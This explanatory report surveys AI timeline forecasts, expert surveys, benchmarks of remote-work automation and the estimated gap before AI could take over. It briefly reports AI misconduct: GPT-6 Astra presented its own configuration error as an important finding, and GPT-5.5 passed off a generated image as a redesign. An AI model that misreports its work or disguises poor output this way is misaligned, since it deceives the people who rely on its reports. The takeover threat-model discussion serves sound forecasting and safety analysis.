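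Greenblatt's median for TED-AI, AI that beats the best human experts at virtually everything, is about the same as his median for this physical milestone. When a reader asked why, he explained that either could come first. If AI improves rapidly through software alone, it surpasses the experts before there are many robots, which follow soon after. If progress is slower, factories and armies could run on AI while its key skills are still within the human range. The medians are close because he is averaging over both kinds of future. A government would need to prepare very differently for a future in which the world's most dangerous systems are in a data centre and people still do the physical work than for one in which AI already operates the weapons.

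Greenblatt has also worked through a sequence backwards. In autumn 2025, when Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, he wrote out for Redwood Research what would have to happen first. He took the timeline of *AI 2027*, compressed it to 60% of its length and ended it in March 2027:

- By September 2026, AI makes research engineers about five times faster.
- By December 2026, AI can fully or almost fully automate research engineering.
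- By February 2027, AI can do the same for AI R&D as a whole.
- In March 2027, a company finishes training powerful AI.

The last three steps take about three and a half months in total. Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance, mainly because it required progress much faster than existing trends. He wanted to find earlier events that would show, before the deadline, whether Anthropic was right. A single date can't provide these early checks, which are probably the best practical reason to write out the steps.

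### Christiano's warning and the November revisions

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reported that he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 and warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

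Wells quoted Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped the real figure was lower because governments might slow development.

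In the interview with Patel, he said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without slowing down for precautions. These figures agree fairly well with the coin flip, since a constant risk of about 21% a year adds up to 50% over three years. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his estimates imply that in well over 30% of the futures where superintelligence arrives within the year, a takeover follows in the same year, with almost no gap between the two.

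Christiano forecast takeover itself, so his probability of takeover capability must be at least as high, and is probably higher. News reports sometimes lost such distinctions. Gibbs wrote that Christiano suggested AI "may try to take over" within three years, which is a weaker claim because an attempt can fail. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gave a firmer number than Christiano had, because Christiano said only which of two figures, one ten times the other, was closer.

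Christiano spoke within days of METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considered METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' work, so AI must speed up researchers by much more than it speeds up overall progress. She estimated that it speeds up researchers perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She didn't offer this as her median forecast, but it makes her April dates look too late.

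Cotra's tenfold estimate also counts against Greenblatt's earlier forecast. In autumn 2025, he expected AI to make research engineers perhaps twice as fast by early 2027, and he thought the sequence that included the fivefold speed-up was very unlikely. Cotra's estimate covers all of a researcher's work, so the two measures aren't identical, but ten times is well above both of his figures.

Others revised their forecasts in the same month. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for automated research to 2027. Before that, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Mowshowitz reported that Patel had come to expect superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remained.

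### How much these judgements can show

The forecasters treat their numbers as provisional. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that his timelines had lengthened in the week before he published them, after shortening much more over the preceding months. During those months, his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 had risen from about 15% to a little under 30%. The largest cause was seeing AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, when the results were easy to check. He expects to change his figures but still gives precise ones, because he thinks rounding them to the nearest 5% or 10% would make them slightly worse.

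Cotra had a similar experience with a much easier question. In January 2026 she forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newly released model, with a range from about 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was already much too conservative. She could check it because it covered one year and a quantity that METR measures regularly. Forecasters can't correct their estimates of the gap between automated research and a possible takeover this way, because nobody has ever observed such a gap.

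Forecasters also rely on one another. Alexander mostly defers to AI Futures Project for his timelines, and favors Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's. One reason is that he can't entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow the discovery of better algorithms. He calls another reason "cowardly". Anyone who defers this way should also revise when the source does. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

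Greenblatt borrowed the idea of parity from Cotra and other milestones from AI Futures Project so that readers could compare the forecasts. He thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion on his post about Anthropic. A year later, Cotra thanked him for help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. When Cotra found AI agents less useful than she had expected, she wrote that she was "largely deferring to the consensus in my local social circle" that this didn't matter much.

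Several of these forecasters also use METR's measurements as a main piece of evidence. If those measurements exaggerate what AI can do in real jobs, all of their forecasts are probably too early. Agreement among these forecasters is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among people who had worked separately.

Their disagreements are more useful, because they raise questions that other evidence could help settle. Cotra and Lee differ mainly over how soon AI could run physical industry. Alexander and Kokotajlo differ over whether limited computing power would hold back automated researchers. Erdil's long forecast depended on whether scaling up computation would be enough. These exchanges are less helpful for learning why other people expect slow progress. Alexander wrote that the smartest people he knew with late timelines were at the research group Epoch, and that they seemed to rely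 mostly on diffusion being very hard. Someone from Epoch told him this wasn't true, and he added a note promising to look into it.

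## Surveys and forecasting platforms on the time between milestones

Surveys and forecasting platforms gather answers from hundreds or thousands of people, most of them outside this small group of forecasters. None of the main ones appears to include a question about the time between AI automating remote work and AI becoming capable of a takeover. The closest questions are about the time between AI matching people at their work and AI far exceeding them.

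### From human-level AI to much better AI

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is much harder to reach than remote work automation because it includes physical work. In the combined forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

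They also asked random groups of about 300 respondents what would follow HLMI. Müller and Bostrom (2016) had asked 170 people a similar question in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, but their question started from a less capable AI, one that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The table gives the median answers.

| Survey | What follows human-level AI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
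|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 10% | 75% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 | Same | 10% | 60% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Technological progress becomes dramatically faster worldwide | 20% | 80% |

If the probability rises in a straight line between the two answers from 2023, it passes 50% about 24 years after HLMI. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance within two years would imply 79% within 30, well above the 60% that respondents gave. They seem to think that if AI doesn't pull far ahead of people fairly soon, something may be holding it back.

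Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but the medians for what comes after it didn't change. So the surveyed researchers, as a group, came to expect HLMI sooner but didn't expect a shorter gap after it. Round-number answers could mask a small change, though.

Another question in the same survey makes a fast transition look more likely. It described an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct. But a straight line through the last row of the table gives only about a 26% chance of dramatically faster progress within five years. The two results can be reconciled, since the argument claims only that this "could" happen, but readers could get quite different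 impressions of expert opinion depending on which one is quoted.

### Why two similar questions gave dates 70 years apart

The discrepancy in the dates was much larger. Grace and colleagues asked 774 other respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI, even though occupations are made up of tasks and AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

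*High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* reports a gap in both surveys. In 2016, the forecasts were 2061 for high-level machine intelligence and 2136 for full automation of labour. In 2022, they were 2060 and 2164. The organisers assigned the two questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities:

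- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Respondents who got the occupations question first had to forecast dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
- "Occupations" may bring physical work to mind more than "tasks" does.
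- Some respondents may have forecast when AI would replace workers, although the question told them to consider only whether it could.

For the first explanation to hold, respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption. The second and third seem more plausible, but nobody has tested them separately. The dates by which respondents gave a 10% chance, 2027 and 2037, are only a decade apart, so the wording mainly affected how much weight they gave to very late outcomes.

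Respondents most often named computing and mathematical occupations as likely to be among the last jobs automated, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. People do much of that work at a computer, so respondents who gave these answers would presumably put 99% remote work automation near the end of the whole process, whereas Kokotajlo puts it first among his four events.

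Another question in the survey gives some reason to trust the earlier date more. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their area had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for all occupations. But this method assumes steady progress. Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, instead favors a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski that combines the HLMI and all-occupations questions. In that analysis, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

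Forecasts also depend on how a question is asked. The half of respondents who supplied years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the half who supplied probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. All the questions in the table above used fixed years, which tends to produce later forecasts. If the organisers had asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median gap might have been well below 24 years.

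### The gap on Metaculus

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post and update forecasts, people directly estimate the number of months between the creation of a "(weak) AGI" and that of the first "superintelligent AI". A user called casens wrote the question in December 2021. In the second half of 2026, the median was 28.1 months, from 357 forecasters. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 8.45 to 117 months (nearly ten years).

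The median Metaculus forecast for the gap was 42.2 months in November 2024, 29.9 months in mid-2025 and 32.6 months in October 2025. The probability forecasters gave to a gap of more than 50 years changed less, from about 11% in late 2024 to 12% in mid-2025.

For this question, a superintelligent AI must be able to do anything people could do in 2021, including professional sport, as well as the best of them, or be able to learn to do so within a week. The interval therefore starts early, at "weak AGI", and ends at a demanding standard. Even so, Metaculus forecasters give a little under a 50% chance that it takes less than two years, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave only 10% for an interval that starts later. The format may explain part of the gap between these estimates, but probably not most of it.

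The site's forecasts are hard to reconcile. The median date for the first weakly general AI is September 2027, and adding the 28-month gap gives January 2030 for superintelligence. That is ten months before the median date for the first general AI, November 2030, even though an AI that could do everything as well as the best humans would surely be general. Medians of long-tailed distributions don't add, so the implied date for superintelligence is probably about a year later than the simple sum, but that still leaves almost no time between general AI and superintelligence. Different people may also be answering the questions, since the two date questions have about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, five times as many as the gap question.

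Forecasters haven't yet been able to learn from their mistakes on the gap question, because it can't be settled until both kinds of AI exist. Its scheduled resolution date is in 2200.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The survey question closest to remote work automation comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Through this panel, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026.

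The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as the human labour. A footnote to the results gives a different definition, based on top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, so it is a little unclear which definition the forecasts refer to.

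Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it would happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047. Someone who gave the experts' median answers would therefore give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

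Other groups expect a milestone at least as demanding much sooner. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030 among people who took a forecasting survey about 2025. A milestone at least as demanding shouldn't come sooner, so wording can't easily explain the 20-year difference, which probably reflects who answered.

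Panelists haven't been asked when superintelligence would follow AGI, but they have rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale whose top level is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave that level an average probability of 11%. An AI takeover would presumably belong at that level. If the experts saw it that way, their average probability of a takeover by 2040 can't be much above 11%. The probability that AI will be capable of a takeover by then could still be much higher.

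LEAP also shows how wording can distort a result. Panelists considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, criticised the use of only three scenarios. Readers then noticed that the institute had reported a 23% probability of rapid progress, although panelists had forecast what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best match. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have given the same answer. The institute corrected the error in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

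### Inferring the gap that nobody asked about

The gap between remote work automation and takeover capability has three parts, of which the researchers' survey covers only one:

time from remote work to takeover capability = (time from remote work to every task) + (time from every task to vastly better AI) − (time from takeover capability to vastly better AI)

The first part is the time AI needs to master physical work after office work. The last part is subtracted because AI could probably take over before it was vastly better than people at every profession. Even a 24-year answer to the survey question, which gives the middle part, is compatible with a very short gap. Suppose physical work takes five years longer than office work. If AI becomes capable of a takeover 20 years before it is vastly better than people at every profession, the gap is nine years. If it does so 28 years before,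 the gap is one year.

Subtracting one survey's date from another's doesn't give a meaningful estimate of the time between milestones, because the surveys involve different people, years and definitions. For example, LEAP experts put AI that can do non-physical work in 2050, while respondents to the 2023 survey put AI that can do every task in 2047. Subtracting these dates would imply that AI can do all work three years before it can do non-physical work.

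A reader of AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey, made the stronger objection that AI could kill everyone before anyone had observed either HLMI or full automation of labor, so dates for them are little help in judging the danger. The objection is right that neither milestone has to come before takeover capability. But the forecasts are still somewhat informative about the danger, because the same improvements in AI would bring both milestones and takeover capability closer.

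Questions about catastrophe don't measure the time between milestones. The median survey respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Both figures depend partly on whether AI systems would try to take over and succeed. Forecasters who correctly predicted extinction also couldn't be rewarded for it.

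### Who answers, and how earlier forecasts turned out

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, estimates differed widely between groups of respondents. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI, while respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors gave a median of 50%. The conference group had a response rate of 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors, and provided 72 of the 170 responses, so a different mix of invitations would have changed the overall median of 75%.

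Grace and colleagues had a broader sample and described the topic only vaguely in their invitations, to avoid attracting people with strong views. Only 15% responded, but response rates were similar across most of the groups they checked. Of the respondents, 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. This makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the results, but it also means most answers came from people who had given the question little thought. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the lack of a track record on AGI the most important limitation of such surveys.

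Forecasters have done fairly well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with year-end results. Forecasters expected a score of 1.1 on a test of open-ended machine-learning problems, and the best AI reached 1.13. On a test of fixing real faults in Python code, they expected 88% and it reached 80.9%. They underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. In spring 2026, LEAP experts expected AI to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

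Longer-range forecasts seem to have been too early in some cases and too late in others. In 2016, researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2020. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which checked the forecasts in 2023, marks both as not achieved. Later surveys repeated 18 of the tasks from the 2016 survey, and the expected dates moved later for 15 of them.

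Asterisk lists 2051 as the date by which researchers expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. But Grace and colleagues note that DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2024. Although the two contests differ, this result makes 2051 look much too late.

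These are only a few tasks, but they suggest that researchers underestimated AI's progress in abstract reasoning more than its progress in handling objects. If this pattern continues, AI could do nearly all remote work much earlier than the survey dates imply, while still depending on people for physical work.

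## Tests of how much remote work AI can do now

How soon AI could do nearly all remote work depends partly on how much it can do already. Researchers test this by giving AI agents tasks that clients or employers normally pay people to do. AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out work in many steps. By November 2026, the best agent was completing about two in five freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. But when Epoch AI tried the latest models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of employees. On this evidence, AI was still well short of even the 90% version of remote work automation.

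The table covers the three main tests. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared the first two in February. The scores for the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's own tasks are more recent.

| Test | Source of the tasks | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 past projects by freelancers | People compare the AI's work with the freelancer's | 41.3% of projects at least as good (November 2026) |
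| GDPval | 1,320 tasks that experts wrote for 44 occupations | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | 74% of comparisons won or tied (February 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from work at Epoch AI | Epoch applies the standards it has for employees | 65% of requirements met (October 2026) |

### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index began with 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the organisers kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, with a median of 11.5 hours, and charged a median of $200. In one project, the agent must redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape, then deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Three reviewers vote on whether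 a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as meeting the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between reviewers.

When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. Many of the failures were amateurish or incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped too early. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports the scores Anthropic published in November: 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score corresponds to about 99 projects, and the other two models' scores differ by one project.

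Some of the increase since 2025 came from better working conditions. At first, agents had one hour and $30 for each project, with little of the relevant software installed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the second agent approved it or the money ran out. But GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% under much the same conditions, so better models probably account for most of the later progress.

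The index overrepresents design, video and audio work because reviewers had to be able to judge the results by looking or listening. AI is generally weaker at these than at text, so the score may understate how well AI would do on self-contained written work.

Grading such projects is difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match people's overall acceptance rate for older models, but the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude and misshapen 3D model. A judge has to open the model in the right program and inspect it to notice the deception, which current agents do poorly.

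The hours a freelancer spent on a project also poorly predict whether AI can do it. Success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that took people longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. Forecasts that extrapolate the length of tasks AI can do usually assume that longer tasks are harder, which seems true of coding but not of remote work in general.

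### Office tasks with everything supplied

OpenAI's GDPval covers more ordinary office work. It has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations that people do largely on computers, chosen from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experts wrote the tasks, which take professionals about seven hours on average. One task is to prepare a price quotation for a medical equipment manufacturer, and another is to write a private investigator's report on an insurance claim. Graders choose between the AI's work and a professional's, or declare a tie. In February 2026, they preferred the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro 60% of the time and declared a tie another 14%.

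AI's economic effects remained muted, the researcher Anson Ho noted in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), although a person who won or tied 74% of such comparisons with an experienced colleague would seem well qualified for the job. Employers can be slow to adopt new technology, but Ho thinks the mismatch also arises because the test consists of clean tasks with a clear end.

Brand and Burnham argue that someone has already done part of the job by the time the AI receives a GDPval task. Each task comes with the necessary information and nothing irrelevant, whereas an office worker has to find the right files among many others. The AI also can't ask what the client really wants, show a draft or consider the company's wider plans. They expect that if AI did nearly all such tasks well, professionals would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers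 already do with coding agents. This could make professionals much more productive without replacing them.

GDPval scores may also exaggerate how well AI does on unfamiliar tasks. Mercor, a company that tests AI on professional work, has an extended version of GDPval with private tasks. Five recent models scored between 78.6% and 86% on the public tasks, but between 57.8% and 65.3% on Mercor's version. Claude Fable 5 lost 13 percentage points and went from the lowest score of the five to the highest, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 27 points. If Mercor's tasks were simply harder, the models should have lost roughly similar amounts, so some models had probably become better at the public tasks in ways that didn't carry over to new ones.

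### Epoch's attempts to automate its own work

In February 2026 Ho tried to get AI agents to do three of his own tasks. The first was to rebuild a website where visitors can experiment with an economic model that has more than forty parameters. The agent's site worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real model. The second was to write an article from data he supplied. After two rounds of feedback, with around forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The third was to copy a finished article onto two websites, which takes him about two hours and hardly any thought. One agent managed to copy the main text to one of the sites but invented the footnotes.

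Ho thought AI would have an even chance of succeeding at each task by sometime between late 2027 and early 2029. He didn't expect to lose his job then, because he would move on to whatever AI still did badly. For instance, if AI could write better questions for Epoch's podcast, the staff would mainly contribute by asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho expects to keep shifting his work in this way for some years after AI can do large parts of his present job. People often can't tell what the next obstacle will be until AI has overcome the previous one, so he thinks forecasts that reduce a job to a few known tasks will tend to be too early.

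Epoch later turned his experiment into a regular test. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was studying.

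The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. Again, none met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capability.

An AI that meets 65% of the requirements may still be far from doing the work, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones and a single serious mistake can make the whole result unusable. If a task has ten requirements and an AI has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. It would need a 93% chance on each requirement to complete half of such tasks without a fault. Real mistakes tend to occur together, so the true figures would be less extreme. Even so, partial scores can rise for a long time before AI completes many tasks, and the completion rate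 may then climb quickly.

Another test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, shows a similar difference. It has 122 public tasks based on long professional workflows, with outcomes that graders can verify. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 77.4% but passed only 45.9% of the tasks, presumably because the score gives credit for partly finished work.

Epoch's test may make AI look slightly less useful than it is, because Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

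### When AI can check its own work

On some software projects, AI can do far more than these results suggest. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't require new ideas. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes at a given success rate. He estimated that the horizon for a 50% success rate was between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026, assuming the AI could spend about as much as a person's work would cost. This was about 20 times the horizon on METR's usual software tasks, while he had expected about four times. He thought the horizon for a 90% success rate was much shorter.

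This is because AI can write its own tests, change the program, see whether the results improve, and repeat this thousands of times. It still makes poor decisions, but the tests reveal many of them and it can try again. AI companies can also use automatic checks in training, rewarding a model whenever its program works.

Greenblatt separates these two advantages. An AI company can grade some tasks during training even though the AI can't easily check its own answers while it works. He thinks AI does much worse on these tasks than on ones it can check itself, and that the further drop in performance on tasks that are hard for anyone to check is smaller. If he's right, much of AI's strength on large software projects comes from testing its work as it goes, and better training alone may not make it as strong at other jobs.

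In his own trials, Greenblatt gave AI agents two software projects that he thought would each take one person 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, much of which he could reuse, and occasionally reminded the agents of their priorities. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program was better than an existing commercial product in some respects, or nearly so, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but seemed likely to remain mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code in both was low quality.

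The agents did much worse on an AI research task that required improving something experts had already optimised. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. The results were easy to check, but the agents were bad at finding promising ideas and deciding how long to spend on each, so they mostly made small adjustments. They had the same weakness in safety research, where they often mistook poor work for good. Greenblatt could partly make up for this by having them do everything more thoroughly, including a lot of work of little value. He thinks AI's judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

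This matters for the order of the milestones because most AI research isn't easy and cheap to check. Experiments can be very expensive, and much of the work depends on research taste. Greenblatt therefore expected even very strong performance on easily checked software tasks to speed up AI companies only moderately before something else held them back.

AI's largest achievements since then have also tended to be easy to check. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes software migrations that the company's engineers could not otherwise have carried out, and a computer-verifiable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the model wrote in 30 hours. A computer can check every line of a formal proof but can't reliably tell whether a research plan is sensible, which helps explain why a model can do this and still fail at Epoch's office tasks.

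### Does a large project require long work?

Christiano replied to Greenblatt that the size of a project can mislead people about what AI can do. Suppose an unlimited number of people could work on the project, but each had to leave after a fixed time and hand over to someone new. Christiano thinks the more relevant horizon is the shortest stay that would still let them finish.

For many checkable projects, that stay could be short. Someone copying an existing program can pick one test that the copy fails, look at how the original behaves and fix that problem without breaking anything else. A newcomer might make steady progress this way within a few days, even if the whole project takes years. A search for security flaws is also easy to divide, because different people can look in different places. Christiano thought the horizon on Greenblatt's tasks might be a few days or a week by this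 measure.

He predicted that a large team working this way would write messy code and make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover, and he thought AI was already failing in roughly that way. The later work on Fermat's Last Theorem also fits his account. According to Hinchcliffe, about 1,000 agents took part, and a formal proof divides naturally into steps that a computer can check separately. No agent could have worked on it for more than 30 hours, although an AI may do in that time what would take a person much longer.

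Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought it reasonably likely that the horizon was only days or a week by Christiano's measure. He noted that he had not assumed unlimited labour, but AI budgets of 1% to 100% of the human cost. His main answer was that a short horizon by Christiano's measure could still have large effects. An AI that can only complete week-long projects is of limited use to a research company, but one that can work for a week at a time and hand over well enough for its successors to finish much longer projects might speed up AI R&D a great deal. AI may also become better than people at handovers, because it can absorb long written notes very quickly.

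Christiano agreed that this could happen, perhaps even with the horizons of that time, but said it would imply a different kind of AI, one that was weaker at learning on the job and did best in areas close to its training. People would stay closely involved for longer, and there would probably be less reason to worry about AI's goals early on. If so, AI could greatly accelerate research some time before it could take over, since a takeover would presumably involve unfamiliar problems that nobody had divided into checkable steps.

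### Work outside the tests

Most of these tests end when the AI hands in its work, whereas employees remain responsible for what happens afterwards. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work with direct client contact, such as tutoring and customer service, and work that takes a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary employment, in which agents handle changing duties and follow an organisation's rules for a simulated nine-hour day. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If the result of each day were independent of the others, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time. Employees have bad days too, but they can often fix the problems the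 next morning, and a one-day test can't show whether AI would do the same.

The tests also provide little evidence about learning on the job. Employers accept mistakes from new staff because they expect fewer mistakes after a few months. An agent that starts each task afresh could score the same on its hundredth task as on its first, and still be much less useful than a person who started with a lower score and improved. Results from small trials aren't encouraging. Ho's forty comments fixed some problems in the article, but new ones appeared, and Greenblatt found agents unimpressive at using advice. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered graphic for it.

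Tests can't easily include work that is hard to check, because graders need to recognise a good result. Graders can compare two floor plans in an afternoon, but they might have to wait years to find out whether a manager hired the right people or a scientist chose the right problem. AI could therefore score close to 100% on tests and still be unable to do jobs that consist largely of such decisions. But people often make these decisions badly too, and AI only has to do as well as they do.

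Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't establish that AI had reached a 99% threshold. If an agent succeeded on all 240 projects, its true failure rate on projects of that kind could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Reviewers also disagree with each other more than 1.2% of the time. The projects come from only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the remote jobs that take longest to automate may well be in the other 41.

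## Extrapolating trends to a date for automated work

To estimate when AI will automate work, forecasters take a quantity that grows fairly regularly and extrapolate it to the value at which they think AI could do the work. They have mainly used the length of software tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of AI companies or their suppliers. They use the first two to estimate a date for Automated Coder (AC), the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. They can use revenue to estimate a date for remote work automation itself, but revenue measures AI's ability only indirectly.

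If the quantity doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(required value ÷ present value)

The logarithm gives the number of remaining doublings. Making the required value ten times as large adds only 3.3 doublings, so forecasters can disagree widely about that value and still get fairly similar dates. An error in the doubling time often matters more because it changes the length of every doubling.

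### Time horizon

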